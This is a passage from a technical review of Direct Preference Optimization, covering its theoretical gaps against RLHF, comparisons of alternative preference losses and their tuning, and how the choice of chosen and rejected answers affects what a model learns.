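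The smallest example has three answers, A, B and C, each with a probability of one third under the reference policy. The dataset has two pairs, one from a labeller who preferred A to B and one from a labeller who preferred B to A. Because these preferences contradict each other, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which any policy reaches if it makes A and B equally probable. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and puts 99% on C, which no labeller has judged.

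IPO has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note in an appendix that when one of three answers never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss, because it fixes only the ratio between the other two answers' probabilities.

RLHF handles the example differently. The reward model learns equal scores for A and B, but the data don't constrain its score for C. If it happens to give C the same score, the KL penalty makes the reference policy the only optimal one, with probability one third on each answer. If it overrates C by 1 and beta is 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 58%, and the penalty keeps it from going higher. A separate reward model therefore doesn't supply the missing information about C, but the penalty limits the damage because it applies to every answer the policy might write. Badly overrating an answer can still do a lot of harm,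 and Rafailov and colleagues describe unreliable scores for unfamiliar answers as one of the two usual explanations for over-optimization in RLHF.

The null-space argument describes solutions the loss permits, but training may never reach them. In the three-answer example, the margin is already zero at the reference policy, so running DPO on both pairs together wouldn't change the policy at all. Real networks do change, because answers share parameters and changing the probability of one answer affects others. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a toy version of text generation, with three choices at each step, a small recurrent network and a single preference pair. After SFT on the chosen sequence, they trained with DPO, IPO and a third loss of the same family. All three shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

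They also trained summarization models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the training statistics with win rates. Among DPO runs, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate, as one would expect if many different policies fit the pairs about equally well. So the coverage assumption is far from literally true for a language model, and DPO works as well as it does because the network often generalizes sensibly from the answers in its training data.

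### Rewards the policy cannot express

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it cannot adjust each answer's probability separately. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can make DPO disagree with RLHF even when the Bradley-Terry model is true, the labels are unlimited and training finds the exact minimum.

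DPO can be viewed as looking for the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express. Closeness depends on how well a reward predicts the labels, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, these weights don't matter, because the same reward is right for every pair. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the reward it finds depends on the weights.

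Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so each answer starts with a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more probable and B less probable, and lowering it does the reverse. The policy therefore cannot raise the probabilities of both A and B relative to C, even though both have higher true rewards than C.

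If almost all the data compare A with C, DPO sees that people prefer A and raises θ to match. This makes A more probable, but it also makes B, the best answer of all, less probable. If almost all the data compare A with B, DPO lowers θ and B gains. With beta at 1, the numbers are:

| Pairs in the data | θ | Probability of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
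| Almost all A against C | 1.0 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| Almost all A against B | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 |

In the second row, DPO has reversed the preference between A and B and made the policy worse than the one it started from, even though every label in the data was honest. This happens only when the counts are quite lopsided. If A-B and B-C comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once A-C comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as frequent as either.

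The reference policy gives each answer a third of the probability, so poor coverage isn't the cause here. Song and colleagues argued that DPO needs broad coverage to find the best policy, and Gopalan and colleagues use this example to show that broad coverage alone isn't enough.

RLHF would do better with the same one-parameter policy, provided its reward model learned the three rewards correctly. It would then adjust θ to raise the average reward of the policy's own answers, whatever the mix of pairs in the data. Lowering θ from zero raises that average, so RLHF would move towards B. But a reward model also has limited capacity, and if it can't express the true reward, its errors will depend on the pair counts too. RLHF has an advantage here because its reward model is separate from the policy, so a limitation of the policy doesn't distort the reward.

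Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number, δ, which helps explain the labels but isn't part of the policy:

loss = −log σ(margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)) + λ × penalty on δ

In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 1). The policy can represent the first part by lowering θ but can't represent the second. The second part gives A and B the same reward, so to a first approximation it doesn't affect where RLHF would move θ. AuxDPO uses the δ values to fit the second part, and the policy then fits the first part regardless of the pair counts.

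The penalty keeps δ to this role. Without it, the δ values could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. To compute the penalty, the method multiplies each δ by the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for that answer, averages the products over the dataset, and takes the squared size of the result. For large beta, where the policy stays near the reference, the method provably finds approximately the RLHF solution. The δ values add only two parameters per pair, but the penalty needs gradients from the reference policy that ordinary DPO doesn't compute.

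AuxDPO usually beat DPO, IPO and another DPO variant in experiments on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with ten options each, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 25.4% before training on UltraFeedback. After training, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs were made from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, with scores of 46.6% and 52.0%.

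Training on general chat preferences seems unlikely to teach a model enough law or chemistry to explain the 12-point gain over DPO. Some of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers, which can change benchmark scores a lot. The results suggest that AuxDPO is worth trying, but they don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.

It is hard to say how much this premise matters for large models. A model with billions of parameters can probably fit most of the labels in an ordinary preference dataset. Wills and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of networks, that the error from limited capacity vanishes as the network grows. The risk is likely greater for small models and for training that adjusts only a few added parameters.

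### Runs that stop before the optimum

With one label per pair, the DPO loss usually has no finite minimum, so no run can reach it. Even when a minimum exists, the gradient shrinks as training approaches it, and training normally ends on a schedule. Wills and colleagues account for this by adding the remaining training error to their bound on the excess loss. They also show that if the loss is ε above the lowest possible value, ranking accuracy is at most √(2ε) below its best possible value. In the worst case, an excess of 0.02 could therefore lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee nearly optimal ranking.

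Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which training raised the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's above its value under the reference policy. The preferred answer may still be the less probable of the two.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the best RLHF policy makes every chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. This condition can fail if the chosen answer starts out much less probable, for example 148 times less, a log difference of −5. With a true reward gap of 0.2 and a beta of 0.1, the best RLHF policy raises that difference by only 2, to −3, which leaves the rejected answer about 20 times more probable.

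That conclusion seems too strong. The substitution behind DPO works whether the final log difference is positive or negative. A reward gap of 0.2 means people prefer the chosen answer 55% of the time. With enough labels to show this, DPO would also settle at −3. The example shows that neither method guarantees that the preferred answer ends up more probable.

DPO and RLHF can disagree when a run has only one label for the pair. DPO's ideal gap is then infinite, so with enough training the chosen answer should become more probable than the rejected one. But if it starts 50 units of log-probability behind, which can happen simply because it is longer, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to less than 0.007 by the time the two are level, and the run may well end before then. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that favour the chosen answer outright. This is less clearly desirable when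 the answers differ greatly in length, because the shorter one tends to be more probable whatever its quality.

Reinforcement learning also stops short of its optimum. The original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows this in an experiment where the true reward was known. They trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier for both the preference labels and the true reward. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's score directly. If both methods had solved the same problem, they would have tied, so PPO must have been some way from the best policy.

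Stopping DPO before it reaches the optimum isn't always harmful. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting, and when each pair has only one label, it does part of what the KL penalty was supposed to do. With such data, a developer who trained DPO to the optimum that the equivalence argument assumes would get a policy that gives rejected answers zero probability, however close the original judgments were.

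## How DPO compares with other losses on the same pairs

IPO and AuxDPO are two of the losses that researchers have proposed as improvements on DPO, and Li counts more than twenty such losses. The papers that introduce them usually report a gain over DPO, but they use different starting models, datasets and tests, so nobody can rank the losses from the published numbers.

In 2023 few other methods trained directly on preference pairs, and the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues mostly compares it with PPO. Besides the movie-review experiment, the paper covers summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. PPO reached 57% at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness. In a direct comparison of the two methods, human judges chose DPO's summary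 58% of the time. Further SFT on the chosen summaries barely improved the model, which suggests that DPO also learned from the rejected ones. On one-turn dialogues, DPO roughly matched a method that takes much more compute because it samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

Rafailov and colleagues got these results with almost no tuning of beta. That probably helped DPO's reputation for working without tuning, which later experiments only partly support.

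### Twenty losses on the same math pairs

In the controlled study of March 2026, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. The pairs came from the model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems, and the score was accuracy on the test problems. The starting model scored 31.2%. The next table shows plain DPO and a few of the alternatives, including the best and the worst.

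| Loss | Main change from DPO | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | No reference policy, adds an SFT term | 53.89% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | Squared loss with a target gap | 52.36% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad | 50.48% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | None | 49.76% | | |
| SimPO | No reference policy, averages over tokens | 38.23% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

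The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two losses were equally good. Li's correction for 19 comparisons set the significance threshold at 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and should put their effort into data and larger models.

These results make a very large improvement from any variant unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible. Because DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds and each loss had only five runs, a variant would have had to lead DPO by about six points to pass the threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points didn't pass, though a gain of that size would matter to most developers. Li puts the study's power at 80% for a gain of one point, which can't be right at that threshold.

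Li later discovered that the PyTorch tool that shuffled the data never received the seed, so the seeds are also less informative than they look. For twelve of the twenty losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Yet the reported accuracies vary across seeds for all twenty, and the paper doesn't explain how apparently identical runs could give different scores. In Li's main comparison of methods, three DPO runs with different seeds had all scored exactly 51.18%.

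After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three real seeds each. SFT on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K scored highest, at 54.4%, followed by IPO at 52.2%, KTO at 51.2%, DPO at 49.1% and SimPO at 38.7%. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, and a standard test on those six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01. That would miss the strict threshold of the 20-loss study, but IPO had a similar lead in that study, so it may well be the better loss for this model and task. At 7 billion parameters, however, IPO trailed DPO by 2.5 points.

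SimPO's last place may owe more to its settings than to its design. SimPO (simple preference optimization) scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, written a here:

a(answer) = log π(answer) / number of tokens

SimPO loss = −log σ( β a(chosen) − β a(rejected) − γ )

The extra setting, γ, is the lead the chosen answer should have. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. At those values, the expression inside σ reaches zero only when a(chosen) exceeds a(rejected) by 5, which makes a typical token of the chosen answer about 148 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. Hardly any pair can reach that difference, so the gradient weight barely shrinks and training keeps acting on every pair. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a search range of 2 to 8 for SimPO's beta. At a beta of 2, the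 same γ requires a difference of only 0.25, or a factor of about 1.3.

With the same listed settings, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li treats this as evidence that rankings at small scale don't predict rankings at larger scale, but the lead is weak support for that. Each method's scores were identical across seeds, so each effectively had one run, and Li didn't repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seeds. A two-point lead on 1,319 problems could be due to chance. The order also reversed when the program accepted a number in any format, with DPO at 85.0% and SimPO at 81.0%.

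Math pairs are a narrow test of preference tuning. The choice of loss mattered almost entirely on GSM8K, the task that supplied the training pairs. The 1.5B models were spread over 19 points there, but on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, they were within about half a point of one another, and SimPO finished slightly ahead of DPO. Li acknowledges that human preference data might produce a different ranking.

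### Dividing by length

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compared losses on UltraFeedback, which covers general chat. They tried plain DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO. The length-normalized version keeps the reference policy but divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

loss = −log σ( β × L(chosen) − β × L(rejected) )

L(answer) = log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) / number of tokens

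Plain DPO sums the log ratios of all the tokens, so an answer can get a larger implicit reward just by being longer. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 in both answers, and the chosen answer has 300 tokens while the rejected one has 100. The log ratios are then 15 and 5. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 1 under plain DPO and zero with length normalization. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer, plain DPO can lower its loss partly by favouring length.

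The division also changes the meaning of beta. If both answers have n tokens, length-normalized DPO is exactly plain DPO with beta divided by n. Tülu 3 uses a beta of 5, which corresponds to 0.1 in plain DPO for answers of 50 tokens, 0.025 for 200 tokens and 0.01 for 500 tokens. For answers of more than 50 tokens, it therefore lets the policy move further before the gradient weight fades than plain DPO does with the usual beta of 0.1, even though 5 is fifty times as large.

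The next table lists the developers' runs with these losses. All runs started from the same early SFT checkpoint, and each score is an average over a suite of benchmarks.

| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | | | | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |
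| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint, and the developers used it for the released models. But they tried six runs of it and only one of plain DPO, and the best of the six trained for one epoch while plain DPO trained for three. When length-normalized DPO trained for three epochs with the best run's other settings, it scored 53.4, which is 3.9 points below the best run and also below plain DPO. The best run beat plain DPO by only 2.1 points, so plain DPO might have done just as well after one epoch, but the developers list no such run.

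*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the same three losses with a developer in mind who can't run a large search over settings. It varies the settings and tests the models on material unlike the training data. DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO performed about equally well at their best settings, but their performance changed in very different ways away from those settings. Length-normalized DPO was more stable and gave shorter answers on average. Its stability seems a better argument for length normalization than the Tülu 3 table, because a developer with time for only a few runs will probably miss the best settings.

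### Checking two reported gains

Fan and colleagues report some of the larger recent gains over DPO. Despite its name, ξ-DPO is closer to SimPO, since it has no reference policy. It uses the same average log-probabilities per token, but turns their difference into a ratio:

m = (a(chosen) − a(rejected)) / |a(chosen) + a(rejected)|

If the averages are −1.0 and −1.5, m is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Beta cancels out of this ratio. The loss is the squared distance between m and a target, ξ, and is close to zero once m passes the target. To set ξ, Fan and colleagues compute m for every training pair under the starting model and take the 95th or 99.9th percentile.

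The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval. The two Llama rows use the same starting model, but a stronger reward model labelled the pairs used for the second.

| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | ξ-DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | ξ-DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% | 17.9% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.1% | 38.1% | 39.1% |
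| Llama 3 8B, stronger labels | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% |

ξ-DPO beats DPO by 5 to 13 points on the length-controlled win rate. On the raw win rate, though, the two are within a point of each other except on Mistral. So for Llama and Gemma, the judge liked DPO's answers about as much as ξ-DPO's, and most of the reported gain comes from the correction for length. Getting the same raw win rate with shorter answers would be a real advantage, but a narrower one than the length-controlled figures suggest.

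The DPO baseline also had less tuning than SimPO. Fan and colleagues list three values of beta for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and 24 combinations of beta and γ for SimPO. For each starting model, they fixed the learning rate at the value used in the experiments on AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO. Their search ranges include no learning rates for DPO, so DPO may have run at a rate that suits its competitors better. ξ-DPO needed little searching, but a wrong percentile can badly hurt its results. On the Llama pairs with stronger labels, moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%.

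In the two Llama rows, better labels raised plain DPO's length-controlled win rate by 11.7 points, more than the 6.9 points gained by switching from DPO to ξ-DPO on the original pairs.

The baseline is harder to judge in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026). Its method adds a third answer to each pair, which the reference policy writes by always picking the most probable token. If the policy being trained still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, a penalty pushes down the probability of this third answer. Sun reports length-controlled win rates of 46.4% for this method and 41.8% for DPO on Llama 3 8B, and 78.2% and 66.9% on Gemma 2 9B.

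Sun tuned the penalty's settings on AlpacaEval, the same test used to measure the gain, and gives no settings for DPO. The Gemma baseline may also contain a mistake. Sun reports DPO scores of 66.9% length-controlled and 70.4% raw, while Fan and colleagues report the same two numbers the other way round. If Sun swapped them, the gain on Gemma shrinks from 11.3 points to 7.8.

### How much the settings matter

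Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and beta. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3. They tried at least nine combinations of learning rate and beta at each model size. They scored every model on four chat tests graded by a model judge and seven benchmarks that need no judge.

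One of the chat scores is an Elo rating, in which a lead of d points means a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 settings were about 295 points apart, so the best model would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, which gives it a win probability of 73.3%. The worst settings left the model below the SFT model it started from, by about 120 points if the 176-point gain is for the best setting.

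By the same formula, ξ-DPO's length-controlled gains over DPO come to roughly 40 to 115 points. The comparison is rough because the models, data and judges differ, but carelessly chosen settings for the DPO baseline could easily account for a gain of that size.

Settings borrowed from a similar project can perform badly at a different model size. Mahadik and colleagues score each setting by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. In the shared grid, the setting with the best average over all eleven tests at 0.6 billion parameters was also the best at 1.7 billion, but at 4 billion it had a regret of 0.997. On the chat tests, the best learning rate fell from 8e-6 at the smallest size to 4e-7 at the three largest, though several of these values lie at the edge of the tested range.

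Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the model. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for Dolci (a learning rate of 1e-6 and a beta of 0.01) was the worst for UltraFeedback, and the best for UltraFeedback (4e-6 and 0.04) was the worst for Dolci. Some of this may be due to the length of the run rather than the content of the pairs. An epoch took 469 steps on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on Dolci, and a higher learning rate can partly make up for fewer steps. The Tülu 3 developers saw a milder reversal with their 70-billion-parameter model, where a learning rate of 5e-7 scored 1.6 points higher than 2e-7 on one mix of pairs and 3.2 points lower on another.

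The best setting also depends on what the developer wants. The 4B model scored best on the chat tests with a learning rate of 4e-7, and on the other benchmarks with one five times as high. The same settings mostly worked well across the chat tests, but the good settings often differed among the other benchmarks, so tuning on just one of those could easily lower scores on the rest.

Mahadik and colleagues tried choosing settings by the lowest DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs, and it worked badly. The lowest-loss setting had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the other benchmarks, and at 0.6 billion parameters it was the worst setting in the grid for chat. Over all sizes, the rank correlation between a low loss and a good score was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for the other benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

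Losses at different betas aren't comparable, as Kruzhilov's experiments showed, but that explains only part of the problem. When Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same beta, the correlation between the loss and the average score over all the tests still ranged from −0.67 at the smallest size to 0.67 at the largest. The share of training pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly was no better as a general guide. Its correlation with the average score was 0.95 or higher at the two smallest sizes and between −0.40 and 0.11 at the others.

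In an earlier search, Mahadik and colleagues had an optimizer choose 20 settings for each model size to minimize the held-out loss. The lowest-loss run at 4 billion parameters ranked first on the benchmarks that don't use a judge but 16th of 19 on the chat tests. Li reports that one variant's training loss rose to 84, yet its average GSM8K score was 2.8 points higher than plain DPO's. These results are not very surprising, since a policy can learn to rank answers without learning to write better ones.

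Short trial runs on the actual model and data were a better guide. After 600 steps, about 30% of a run, the ranking of settings by average score across all tests correlated with the final ranking at 0.76 or more for every model size except 14 billion parameters, where the correlation was 0.63. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end. A developer could therefore start runs with several settings and stop the weak ones early.

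The study has one training run per setting, so luck accounts for an unknown part of the 295-point spread. The two judge models agreed closely on the chat rankings for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but their rankings for the 0.6B model had a correlation of −0.27, so its chat results deserve little weight. For Dolci, a beta of 0.01 gave the best average across all tests at every model size. This was the lowest value in the grid, so an even lower one might have been better. The main grid didn't include the common default of 0.1.

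### What is simple about DPO

DPO is simple to write and to run, and a developer mainly has to choose the learning rate, beta and the number of epochs.

Finding good values is harder, and the compute required depends mostly on the size of the model and dataset. The 4B runs by Mahadik and colleagues took about 100 GPU-hours each on Dolci, so a grid of nine settings would take about 900 GPU-hours before any evaluation. On UltraFeedback, the same model took about 8 GPU-hours per run, or about 72 for the same grid, so papers comparing losses on that dataset have little reason to skip the search.

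To show convincingly that another loss beats DPO, a comparison would need to tune DPO's learning rate, beta and epochs separately, repeat the best runs with several seeds, and choose the settings on a different test from the one that measures the gain. The comparisons by Li, the Tülu 3 developers, and Fan and colleagues each fall short of this in some way. The main reason to use plain DPO as the default is therefore that no other loss has been shown to reliably beat a well-tuned version of it. For a developer who wants to modify the loss, length normalization is the change most worth trying, because it adds no new setting and seems to reduce the harm from choosing the existing ones poorly.

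## What makes a preference pair useful to DPO

In experiments by Fan and colleagues, better labels raised DPO's win rate more than a better loss function did, so developers may gain more by improving their data than by changing the loss. "Data quality" can mean how good the chosen answer is, how much better it is than the rejected one, or whether the difference between them concerns the skill the developer wants to teach.

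The quality of the chosen answer doesn't by itself determine what DPO learns from a preference pair. Suppose a math prompt has two wrong solutions, one with a slip in the last line and the other nonsense from the start. The chosen answer is poor, but it is much better than the rejected one, and the difference is in the math. If both solutions are correct and only one has bold headings, the pair mostly teaches formatting, even though the chosen answer is excellent.

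### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DPO can improve a model using answers no better than its own. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback after removing every answer from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas SFT on the chosen answers lowered it from 63.9 to 56.1.

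That gain is small, but they got a much larger one with the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3, which averages 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. They took every chosen answer from a larger model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family, without using a judge.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Chosen model's own score | Tülu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
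| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Best of many models, picked by GPT-4o | Lower-scoring answers from the same models | | 63.0 |

The last row is Tülu 3's own preference dataset, which draws on models of up to 72 billion parameters and cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o. Pairs from two small models did just as well. The size rule also labels pairs reasonably well. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs in the third row, its labels matched the rule's 80.5% of the time.

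A simpler experiment shows that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in such pairs. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it averaged 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it averaged 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

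SFT trains a model to imitate everything in the chosen answer, including its faults. DPO pushes the chosen and rejected answers in opposite directions, so whatever they have in common roughly cancels. The remaining difference gives the model a direction, such as "more headings", but no stopping point. A pair of weak answers can therefore improve a stronger model, but DPO can also exaggerate a difference nobody wanted to teach.

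Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that answers yes or no. Suppose one teacher is right on 60% of questions and a weaker one on 50%. On 20% of questions only the stronger teacher is right, and on 10% only the weaker one is. Everywhere else they agree, and the pushes from the chosen and rejected answers cancel exactly. The signal therefore comes only from the disagreements, where it is right two times out of three. Imitating the stronger teacher would drag a student with 80% accuracy down towards 60%, but learning from the disagreements can improve it. In the proof, whether the student improves depends on the sign of:

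(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's

Each α is the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the ideal parameters, for the chosen teacher (c), the rejected teacher (r) and the student (0). The useful part depends on the gap between the teachers but not on how good either is. In a model with many parameters, the overlap is usually close to zero because the teachers' errors mostly point in directions unrelated to the student's. The useful part also shrinks as the student improves. For the same gap, it is about 14 times smaller for a student with 95% accuracy than for one with 80%. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows how delta learning could work there but doesn't guarantee that it will.

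To see how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 possible ways and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but mostly when they came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Once the chosen answers matched that model's level, improving them further added little.

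Two of the 21 datasets made the 8B model worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72B model and their rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model, so even the rejected answers were much better than the 8B model could write. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good behaviour.

### How Olmo 3 built its pairs

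*Olmo 3* (2025) uses delta learning on a larger scale. The dataset for its reasoning model has 200,000 prompts, with chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. The developers filtered only the chosen answers, since a flawed rejected answer may provide a useful contrast.

They tested the pairs on an early 7B checkpoint, with ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
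| Qwen3 32B (chosen answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected answers) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Imitation hurt here even though the chosen answers came from a much stronger model. The developers guess that the checkpoint had already learned from better examples during SFT. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a math competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2. The pairs contrasted a good reasoner with a bad one, so it makes sense that reasoning improved most.

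For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers also wanted pairs picked by a GPT judge. They first updated the Olmo 2 recipe with newer models to write the answers and a stronger judge, but the new pairs were no better than the old ones and sometimes worse. They suspected that the new models were all so good that chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. So they made sure every prompt had some answers from weak models, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. The resulting pairs clearly beat the Olmo 2 data, and combining them with the Qwen3 pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

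The subject of the prompts was a poor guide to what the pairs taught. When the developers added more coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks went down. A coding prompt helps with coding only if the chosen answer has better code than the rejected one, not just if it is longer or more neatly explained.

### When the chosen answer matters most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model as Geng and colleagues, collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and ranked the answers with a reward model. They then varied the chosen and rejected answers separately.

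| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | None | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst quality added only 2.9. But improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers when the rejected one stays the same, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effect of the chosen answer's quality from that of the gap. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, whereas a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen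 answers were identical.

Most of this is compatible with delta learning. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and the pairs in the second experiment may all have been past it. The smallest average gap in that experiment was 1.34 on the reward model's scale. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means the higher-scored response would be preferred 79% of the time, which is already a fairly clear preference.

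The chosen answers were also more useful to imitate. Pan and colleagues found that SFT on the best answers alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 35.8%, almost as much as DPO did. When imitation works that well, the quality of the chosen answer is bound to matter. In the delta learning experiments, imitation lowered performance, so any gain had to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

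The two papers disagree about whether a model trained with DPO can write much better answers than the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect this. But in the other paper, DPO with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores only 17.8% on AlpacaEval, raised the Tülu model's score from 12.2% to 36.1%, about the same as the best result in the table above.

Their own theory doesn't imply a ceiling either. They show that if chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the ideal DPO policy is:

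π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_chosen(y) / π_rejected(y))^(1/β)

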